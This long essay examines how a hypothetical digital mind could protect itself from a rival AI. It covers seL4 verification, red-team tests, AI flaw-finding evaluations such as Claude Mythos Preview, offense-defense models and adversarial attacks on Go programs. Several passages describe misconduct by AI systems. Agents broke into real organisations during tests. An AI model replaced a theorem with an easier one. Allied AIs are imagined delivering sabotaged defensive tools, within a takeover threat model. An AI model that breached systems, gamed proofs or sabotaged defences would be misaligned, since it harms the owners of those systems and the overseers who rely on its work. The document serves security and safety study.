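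The processor runs machine code, which a compiler produces from seL4's C code. The compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own, and it may interpret an ambiguous line of C differently from the people who wrote the proof. The developers therefore use a separate set of tools to prove that the machine code does what the C means, which would also expose a sabotaged compiler. This step relies partly on automatic solvers, which give slightly less assurance than the checker used for the rest of the proof.

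The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside the proofs. On Arm processors, the developers checked about 340 lines of assembly code by hand, along with the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as documented, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices able to read and write memory directly are either absent or well behaved.

That assumption about devices is a serious one for a digital mind because present AI systems do most of their arithmetic on accelerator chips, which access memory directly. Ash could restrict an accelerator with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, but it would then depend on the IOMMU and the software that configures it. Heiser notes another gap: the verification currently applies only to a kernel running on a single processor core, though work on a multicore version is in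 progress. The developers have closed other gaps, and the seL4 Foundation has announced that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors are complete.

The original proof took 11 person-years, or about 20 with the tools and frameworks the team had to build first. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and programming. The original proof was 200,000 lines long for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C, and the collection of proofs has since grown to more than a million lines.

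Heiser says the effort of verifying software grows with the square of the length of its specification, so a specification ten times longer takes about a hundred times the work. Developers can reduce this by dividing a system into independent parts, and ten equal parts would ideally take a tenth of the work of verifying the whole. But the functions of a minimal kernel depend on one another too much to be divided this way, which is a strong reason to keep the kernel small and build everything else in separate pieces on top.

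### The helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested this approach against human attackers in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). As Cofer (2018) recounts, the engineers developed their methods on a small quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013 a red team of professional hackers hired by DARPA gained enough control of the helicopter's original version that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. DARPA says they did this remotely.

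The original mission computer, which talked to the ground station and directed the flight, ran one large program on Linux. Engineers began by placing the whole program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This step added no security, but it let them divide the program into isolated parts. They then rewrote the most critical parts as small separate programs. Boeing's engineers did most of this work, and few of them specialized in verification.

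In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher describes the result as two partitions. One held the security-critical code, which communicated with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other held the camera software, which still ran on ordinary Linux and probably had many flaws.

For the final test, in February 2017, the red team had all the code and documentation and could see the helicopter's external communications. The engineers also gave the team full control of the camera's partition, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded there. Someone had also plugged in an infected USB stick during maintenance. The team attacked while the helicopter was flying with, according to DARPA, two test pilots on board. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

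This is strong evidence that isolation works against skilled people who know the system well. In 2021 DARPA invited the public to steal a drone at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system. But a red team has limited time and money, while a rival mind might spend years on the same target.

The engineers also excluded radio jamming and floods of traffic on the link to the ground from their analysis of the quadcopter, which has the same architecture as the helicopter. They assumed that the encryption was sound. The helicopter's networking code was ordinary C, though an intruder there could only have altered encrypted traffic. The argument linking the separate proofs to the safety of the whole helicopter was informal. The developers say their method works only where security follows from which parts can communicate with which.

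The case that matters most to Ash is an attacker who controls the camera. The attacker can't reach the helicopter's controls but can still send false pictures to the mission software, which has to check whatever it receives. Checking a picture against a map is manageable, but a check on an argument from Birch would be much harder to write.

### How verified systems have failed

Researchers have found many bugs in verified software, even though its proofs are checked by machine. The bugs were nearly always at the boundary of what had been proved.

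*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that keep several computers in agreement even when some fail. It found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, one of which did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once. The other two were in the verification tools, which could accept an incorrect program if something interrupted the prover. The study found no mistakes in the protocols the programmers had proved correct.

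*A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026) gives four further examples, two from versions of CompCert, a verified compiler, and two from libcrux, a library of verified cryptography. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain on which programs hold large sums of money, so he has a practical interest in the question.

| Case | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 16 bugs, including crashes and wrong results | 11 in assumptions about unverified code, 3 in specifications, 2 in tools |
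| CompCert, 2011 | It produced a number too large for its place in an instruction | An assumption that a later program would catch the error |
| A CompCert variant, 2022 | It printed one logical operation in place of its opposite | An unverified final step |
| libcrux signatures, 2025 | The same input gave different keys on different machines | A part whose proof nobody had finished |
| libcrux key exchange | A malformed message could crash the program | A property that nobody had proved |
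| Processor side channels | Programs learned secrets from timing | An assumption that the hardware model was complete |

The last row is the most worrying for a digital mind. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs often share. If Birch's program runs on the same processor as Ash, it can time its own memory accesses to work out which parts of the cache Ash has been using, which sometimes reveals a secret key. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit the way processors run some instructions before confirming that they should run. The processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and a program can use them to read data it isn't allowed to access.

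The timing leak does not reveal an error in the seL4 proof or its specification. The hardware model leaves out timing, and the confidentiality theorem covers only channels in the model. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the model does not capture every channel. The integrity theorem does not depend on the model capturing every channel, so a timing leak alone lets Birch read some of Ash's information but not change it.

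Birch could harm Ash just by reading its memory. If a side channel leaked a megabyte a second, Birch would need about three years to copy a mind with 100 terabytes of memory, but only 32 millionths of a second to copy a 256-bit key. If Birch had already stolen one of Ash's encrypted backups, it could then use the key to read the whole backup. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on mechanisms that would stop programs from learning about each other through timing, and Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, shows that researchers were still working on proofs about them in July 2026. Until those proofs are finished, Ash would do better not to share a processor with anyone it distrusts.

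### How far AI has cut the cost of proofs

A computer can easily check a proof, but finding one has usually taken an expert. Language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects bad guesses and the model can try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, calculated that each line of seL4's code had taken 23 lines of proof and half a day of expert work. He argued that most programmers avoid verification because it costs them more than living with the bugs it would remove. That comparison would change if AI wrote the proofs. AI would also create a need for proofs, since he would rather have it prove its code correct than have people review the code.

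Researchers have measured part of this on seL4 by giving AI systems theorems from the project and counting how many they prove. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result and several earlier ones.

| System | Test | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Selene, a set of easier seL4 theorems | 20% |
| Two small models with extra training on proofs | FVEL, a harder set of seL4 theorems | 8% (88 of 1,077) |
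| He and colleagues' system | FVEL | up to 77.6% |

The system builds a proof one step at a time. A small language model reads what remains to be proved and suggests several next steps. The prover tries each one, and simple rules repair those that almost work. Other tools look for counterexamples so that the system can abandon approaches that can't succeed. The model ranks the remaining options and continues from the most promising. If the search gets stuck, an older automatic prover tries to finish the proof. In tests where people and the system worked together, it reduced the effort experts spent writing proofs by 79.8 percent on average.

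With that saving, the original seL4 proof would have taken a little over two person-years instead of 11. But if effort grows with the square of the specification's length, a fivefold saving lets the same team verify a specification only about 2.2 times as long. The test also starts from theorems that people had already stated, and the system learned from existing proofs written by experts. The test therefore measures how well AI can replace the labour of proving, and gives much less evidence about how well it can choose what to prove. The system's models are tiny by current standards, though, so larger ones with the same training may do better.

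Evidence from outside the lab is more anecdotal. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes a file-compression library that a developer built in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, over about 660 sessions with an AI coding agent. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, a programmer reports approving 200 to 600 changes a day, often from a phone, while AI agents add theorems and automatic checks reject whatever fails. Those numbers show that AI can produce proofs quickly, but they don't measure how important the theorems are.

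Large companies have also begun to rely on verified code. A talk published by Lean (2026) describes a component that Amazon runs in a commercial service to protect people's privacy by adding calibrated random noise to data. It has more than 12,000 lines of proof and generates one common kind of noise over twice as fast as a well-known unverified alternative. Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and verifying the code as its engineers write it.

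Buterin thinks these developments will eventually favour defenders. He rejects the view that defenders must always outspend attackers who search for flaws, even if the attackers use AI. He expects software to divide into a small, heavily verified core that controls everything valuable and many insecure programs around it that have as few permissions as possible. An operating-system kernel would be one such core. The helicopter is an early example of this arrangement.

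He also acknowledges what can go wrong. Programmers may forget to prove the property that matters, or find that stating it is as complicated as writing the program. An attacker may target an unverified part of the system, or the hardware. Even the proof checker may contain a bug. An AI model once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with an easier one. Ten provably equivalent versions of a program could also share the same fatal flaw.

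Buterin proposes describing what a program should do in several ways and having a computer check that the descriptions agree. In the halfway example, the programmer could add that the distances from the answer to a and to b must differ by at most one, and the useless program would fail. Kleppmann expects writing the specification to become the main difficulty as proofs become easier to produce. He regards that as progress, since writing a specification takes far less work than writing a proof by hand.

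### Whether the same methods can protect a mind

Ash can specify much of its container, including which programs may write to its memory and which may use its batteries, and a verified kernel can enforce those rules however clever Birch is. Once someone has written the proof, any number of minds can copy it at almost no expense, and they need not spend more on it as Birch gets richer. If the code meets the right specification, attacks on it fail no matter how much Birch spends, so Birch has to look for a false assumption instead.

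The same approach does not extend easily to Ash's thinking. Suppose Birch writes that a flood will destroy the wetlands unless Ash lends Birch half its stored power this week. Ash should refuse if this is false but may want to agree if it is true. A specification would need to separate good reasons from bad ones in every message Birch could send. Nobody knows how to write that specification, and writing it would be most of the work of building a good judge. Buterin similarly argues that the real purpose of ordinary software is to match human intentions, which people can't inspect well enough to put into a formula.

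The kernel's theorems also don't protect Ash from the message, because Ash has given Birch permission to send it. Everything Ash does afterwards, including handing over the power, is within Ash's own authority. Researchers have proved some properties of neural networks, for example that no small change to a particular picture will alter how the network labels it, but that is far from proving that a network will not accept a dishonest argument.

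Researchers who work on provably safe AI reply that nobody has to specify good judgement. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building AI systems, and the hardware they run on, so that they provably meet requirements that humans set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. Nobody needs to understand the AI, as long as something simpler checks what it does.

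Ash could apply this idea to its batteries. A small verified program could refuse to release more than 2 percent of the remaining energy in a day unless three earlier copies of Ash had signed the request. If Birch persuaded Ash to give everything away, Ash would lose at most about 18 percent in the first ten days (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), which would give the earlier copies time to notice. The limit would hold however persuasive Birch was, provided that Ash couldn't change the rule alone and Birch couldn't persuade the copies too.

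The rule protects only what Ash thought to mention. Birch could ask Ash to spend its energy at home solving Birch's engineering problems, and the rule would allow this. Ash could add a rule against such requests, but each new rule blocks some honest trades, and a list that covered every bad bargain would again require a theory of good judgement. Many harms also depend on facts outside the computer, so a proof about them is only as reliable as the world model it assumes.

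Values are harder to protect than batteries. If Ash's goals were in a separate file, a verified program could prevent anyone from editing it without the earlier copies' consent. But in present AI systems, whatever serves as goals is spread through billions of learned numbers, and a mind that learns from experience changes those numbers all the time. Ash could lock them only by giving up that kind of learning, and if it leaves them open, an argument could change them. The provably safe approach seems right about limiting what a corrupted mind can do, but it offers much less help in keeping a mind from becoming corrupted.

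### Verified computing and independent agents

Miller, Duettmann and Peterson develop their case for secure computing in *Gaming the Future* (2022), which envisions humans and AIs cooperating voluntarily. Miller has spent much of his career on capabilities, the kind of permission that seL4 uses. The book treats seL4 as evidence that a computer system can have secure foundations.

Their argument is stronger than one based on defense alone, because capabilities also let agents cooperate without trusting each other much. Suppose Birch wants to use Ash's forecasting program. Ordinarily, Ash might have to give Birch an account on its machine and hope that Birch did nothing else with it. With capabilities, Ash can let Birch send questions to that one program, and can revoke the permission at any time. This makes trade less risky for Ash, and it lets agents that stay separate get some of the savings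 that Dai expected from merging.

How much this helps them depends on what Ash and Birch want from each other. A verified kernel can enforce a narrow exchange, such as trading forecasts for electricity, but it can't verify that the forecasts are honest or stop Birch from seizing the building. If every agent used the same kernel, they would all share its flaws, so independent minds would have reason to pay for several different designs.

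Miller and his co-authors don't expect anyone to replace today's insecure software in one step. They hope secure systems will grow alongside the old ones until they can take over. They think this might start with blockchains, where a flaw can cause owners an immediate loss and attackers test every system that holds money. The helicopter engineers showed that an organisation can also retrofit an existing system, at least when it divides neatly into parts. Heiser says that building on seL4 has taken rare expertise, which slowed its adoption, although new frameworks are making it easier. Even a digital mind able to rebuild its own software would probably start out on whatever its makers already used.

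## AI systems that find software flaws for attackers and defenders

Ordinary software probably contains thousands of undiscovered flaws, and Ash has to run the software its makers chose until it can replace it. Ash can repair a flaw if it finds it first, but if Birch finds one that Ash doesn't know about, Birch may be able to use it to break in. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the defender has had no days to prepare. Searching for flaws used to require scarce experts, which limited both attackers and defenders. AI systems now do much of the searching, and Ash and Birch could both run the same one.

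In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. Its programme Project Glasswing instead gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws in it before attackers had similar tools.

### What independent testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* the same month. Some tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a deliberately weakened system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

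Each of those tasks tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires dozens of linked steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

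AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, two equally capable models would often differ by three successes by chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model, including the April version, had completed it.

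The institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every try, so the institute can no longer use this set of tasks to find the limit of the model's ability.

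These results come from attacks on easy targets. AISI started the models inside the simulated networks, which had no active defenders, and did not penalize them for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. But it also limited how much text the models could process, and their results were still improving when they reached the limit.

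Later in 2026, AI agents entered real organisations' systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar break-ins during tests that Anthropic misconfigured.

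### How many flaws the defenders repaired

Finding flaws was the quick part of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

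Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 serious. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6 percent were real. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. A repair took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

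The backlog grew over the following months. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for November.

| Date | Flaws reported to open-source projects | Repairs Anthropic knows of | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

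Between those dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers fixed just over three. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Others who examined the figures trust them less. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost nobody had patched anything and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings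 to only 51.3 percent. Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 repairs when its dashboard showed 421.

By November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 had been repaired, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck had also traced the discovery of 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Anthropic has a model to sell and VulnCheck has a service to sell, but both describe flaws being found far faster than they are repaired.

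Glasswing's partners report a similar gap between flaws found and flaws patched. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans added about 5,500 by October. *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, counts just over 9,300 patches so far and notes that the partner figures come from only 33 organisations. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws.

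Flaws get fixed much faster when the people who find them own the code. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7 on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says a main reason for the speed was that they owned the code. Ash would have the same advantage with any software it maintains itself. For other software, it would have to wait for someone else's patch or write its own.

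### A hundred flaws

Seven years before Glasswing, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* how the balance between attack and defense changes when both sides invest more. Their first example is a border wall. A wall along half the border does little good because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited that gap in its successful invasion.

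Suppose two rival agents, Ash and Birch, are both searching for flaws in Ash's software, which has 100 of them. Each agent finds any given flaw with probability f, independently of the other, and Ash immediately repairs every flaw it finds. Birch can use a flaw only if Birch finds it (probability f) and Ash misses it (probability 1 − f), so Birch can expect 100 × f × (1 − f) usable flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds (f) | Expected flaws known only to Birch | Chance that Birch has at least one |
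|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 10% |

At first, better searching helps Birch, the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further improvement leaves Birch with fewer that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expected automated tools to help attackers at first, and to favour defenders decisively if the tools became good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

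The last column matters most to Ash. When f is 0.99, each flaw has a 0.0099 chance of being known only to Birch, so the chance that Birch has no such flaw is 0.9901^100, or about 37 percent. The remaining 63 percent chance that Birch has at least one is close to defeat for Ash if one flaw is enough for Birch to copy Ash or rewrite its goals. Reducing the expected number of these flaws tenfold doesn't make Ash ten times safer until that number is well below one.

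The size of the software matters as much as the quality of the search. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, Birch would expect about ten usable flaws even at f = 0.999, and Ash would need to find all but one in 100,000 flaws to bring the risk back down to 10 percent. This is another reason to keep the code that guards a mind small and to remove its flaws by proof where possible.

### New code, shared tools and slow repairs

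The example assumes that the stock of flaws is fixed, but Ash would want to improve its software. Suppose it installs an update every week, each with 10 new flaws, and finds 99 percent of them before installing it. Birch finds 99 percent of the rest, which gives it about five usable flaws a year. To let only one flaw through in a decade, Ash would have to miss no more than about one in 5,000. It could also update less often and give up some of the improvements.

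Assuming the two searches are independent probably makes Ash's position look worse than it is. If both sides use the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws. If each finds 50 of the 100 flaws and 45 of those are the same, Birch has five usable flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe predicted that highly optimised tools might find overlapping sets of flaws in this way, which would help the defender.

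Anthropic says that as models improve, it sees more cases of separate searchers finding the same flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It will therefore publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

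Overlap helps Ash only if Ash repairs the flaws it finds. Suppose that before Birch attacks, Ash repairs a share r of the flaws it has found. Birch can then use every flaw it finds except those Ash has repaired, or 100 × f × (1 − r × f) flaws. The last column below sets r to 12 percent, roughly the share of reported open-source flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had repaired by November.

| Share each side finds (f) | Ash repairs everything it finds | Ash repairs half | Ash repairs 12% |
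|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 | 87 |

If Ash repairs half or less of what it finds, the predicted shift in the defender's favour never happens, and better tools for both sides keep adding to Birch's list. The 12 percent figure is too pessimistic for a careful defender, since maintainers were still working through recent reports. But it shows that past a certain point Ash gains more from repairing flaws faster than from searching for them better. Ash may be able to test and install a patch in minutes, but some parts of its home, such as the controllers in its solar panels, may not accept updates at all.

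Unequal budgets matter less if Ash searches thoroughly. If Birch finds a share a of the 100 flaws and Ash finds and repairs a share d, Birch can expect 100 × a × (1 − d) usable flaws. When d is 0.99, Birch can expect only one even if it finds every flaw, so a bigger budget gains it almost nothing. When d is 0.5 and a is 0.9, Birch can expect 45. AISI's models got further into its simulated networks when they were allowed to spend more, so a defender with less to spend than its rival could easily end up in the second situation.

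A large gap in tools would have the same effect as a gap in budgets, but so far the gap seems small. The Decoder reported that AISI found GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps on its test The Last Ones, and OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 generally available. In May, Schneier noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. One side is therefore unlikely to keep such a tool to itself for long, and withholding one model gives defenders only a short head start.

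### Whether defenders win in the end

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI overpowers humanity, Buterin says he believes cybersecurity will end up "very defense-favoring". If everyone has a superhuman flaw-finder, he argues, developers will run it automatically on every change and find the flaws before they release the code. An attacker would do a lot of damage if no one else had one.

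He expects flaws to survive in programs whose makers would rather add features than security, and wherever programmers fail to capture what people want. He argues that neither exception applies to preventing an attacker from taking control of the machine keeping someone alive. He cites a trend of falling flaws per thousand lines of code, but it comes from a survey that an AI system compiled, so it is weak evidence. His argument about searching for flaws before release is stronger. A developer who repairs a flaw before anyone installs the program doesn't have to race an attacker, which solves the problem of slow repairs for new code but not for the old code that Ash already runs.

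Schneier, like Buterin, expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually. He thinks AI systems will write more secure software and will find and fix flaws as a normal part of development. But he expects a more dangerous period first, because many systems can't accept patches, owners neglect many others, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing one. Glasswing's backlog fits this description well.

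A dangerous transition is worse for a digital mind than for a company. A hacked company can usually restore its files and carry on. If Birch copies Ash's unencrypted memory, patching the flaw a week later doesn't remove Birch's copy. If Birch rewrites Ash's goals, the altered Ash may not want the patch. Ash could therefore lose its privacy and its goals during the transition, even if Buterin and Schneier are right about how it ends.

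The length of the head start matters for the same reason. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that a six-month lead might be too much for the defenders to overcome. Tom Davidson replied there that a six-month delay seems tolerable, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. This is less reassuring for Ash. Birch needs no new factories to break into an existing computer, so a few months with a better flaw-finder could be enough.

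In that discussion, Abram Demski argued that because AIs in the scenario supply all the defensive technology and the best of them are allied, they could deliver poor versions of any defence that stood in their way. Ash would face the same risk if it got its flaw-finder from Birch or one of Birch's allies. A tool built to find 99 flaws and miss the hundredth would look excellent in almost any test. Ash could check it against tools from unrelated suppliers, if there are any.

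Otto Barten and Sammy Martin are more doubtful that defence will win. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), they rate cybersecurity as "moderately offense dominant" at present, though they call their ratings speculative. They argue that defenders must protect many points while attackers need to breach only one, and that defenders must obey the law. A security company can't break into an attacker's computers, for example, while a hostile AI can steal money and spread to any server it can hack. They concede that lawful defenders may have more money and staff, and the cooperation of the authorities.

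Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem", which holds that if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, defences elsewhere don't matter. This is more a restatement of what "sufficient" means than a theorem, but it fits Ash, which has to guard its inputs and values as well as its code. They conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, and their open questions include the rate of finding zero-days and how quickly defenders adopt new tools. The 2026 figures suggest that flaws are found quickly but defenders are slow to adopt new tools.

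The many-points argument is weaker for software than it appears, because a defender with a good enough tool can search every point. But nobody has yet shown that a defender has found nearly all the flaws in a large program. Mozilla's experience suggests this would be hard to show. If a newer model can find ten times as many flaws as its predecessor did, the predecessor probably missed most of them. If a search finds nothing, Ash still can't conclude that it has found 99 percent of its flaws, because a better tool next year might find hundreds more.

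Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. They doubted that this was possible in missile defence, because interceptors packed densely enough to block every path would interfere with or destroy one another. Without full coverage, some attacking missiles get through, and if both sides fire twice as many, about twice as many get through. A fixed program at least has a finite number of flaws, and a correct repair is permanent. But Birch could send Ash a practically unlimited number of messages, and Ash can't fix a weakness in its own judgement by changing a line of code.

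## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

An attacker can exploit a system's bad judgement without breaking into it. The best-known adversarial inputs are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice, which cause programs that normally recognise objects well to mislabel them. Those programs also make ordinary mistakes, so the problem might fade as AI systems become more capable. Go is a good test of this because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human.

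In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and how likely it is to win, then searches through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

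### How the attacker won

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but it could not see the network's weights. KataGo did not learn from its losses during this training. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

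The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left stray stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though they were already dead, and the attacker passed too. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, the stray stones meant that KataGo got no points for that territory. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as one of Europe's hundred best players, and the attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo in this setting. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13 percent of what KataGo's training had taken. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

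The researchers trained another attacker against the patched KataGo, this time for 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate is 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

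The second attacker won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, KataGo would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, and the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker is a bad player that loses to amateurs, but humans could copy its style. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied its games and then won more than 90 percent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones. A human professional with that lead would almost never lose to anyone. By contrast, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, needed a handicap in his own favour when he played KataGo in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin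 Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

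Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was the KataGo developers' own method, which by then had been running for over a year with more kinds of position. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the hardened KataGo. The third was a new program with a different network design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so information spreads across the board from neighbour to neighbour. The new program used a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly.

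| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's training as share of defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' method, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| Developers' method, May 2024 | New ring attack | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the arms race | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
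| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The 467 percent figure overstates how hard the transformer was to beat, because most of it comes from the 2,223 GPU-days spent on the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took about 410 more GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer program. The transformer program was also weaker than KataGo, though at 32,768 visits per move it played at the level of top humans.

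The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat at 4,096 visits. Before them, an attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training to win 97 percent of games. Afterwards, 7,337 GPU-days produced a win rate of only 59 percent, although the larger figure includes every earlier attacker in the series and a more direct route might take less compute. The defence also added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's own training, and at 512 visits a separately trained attacker needed only 1,401 GPU-days to win four games in five against the defended program. So the defence helped KataGo much more when it searched longer before each move.

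Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources, but that adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence, were harder to stop. They think a program trained against enough different attacks might become fully robust. Wang and colleagues had likewise thought it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo take too many resources to be practical.

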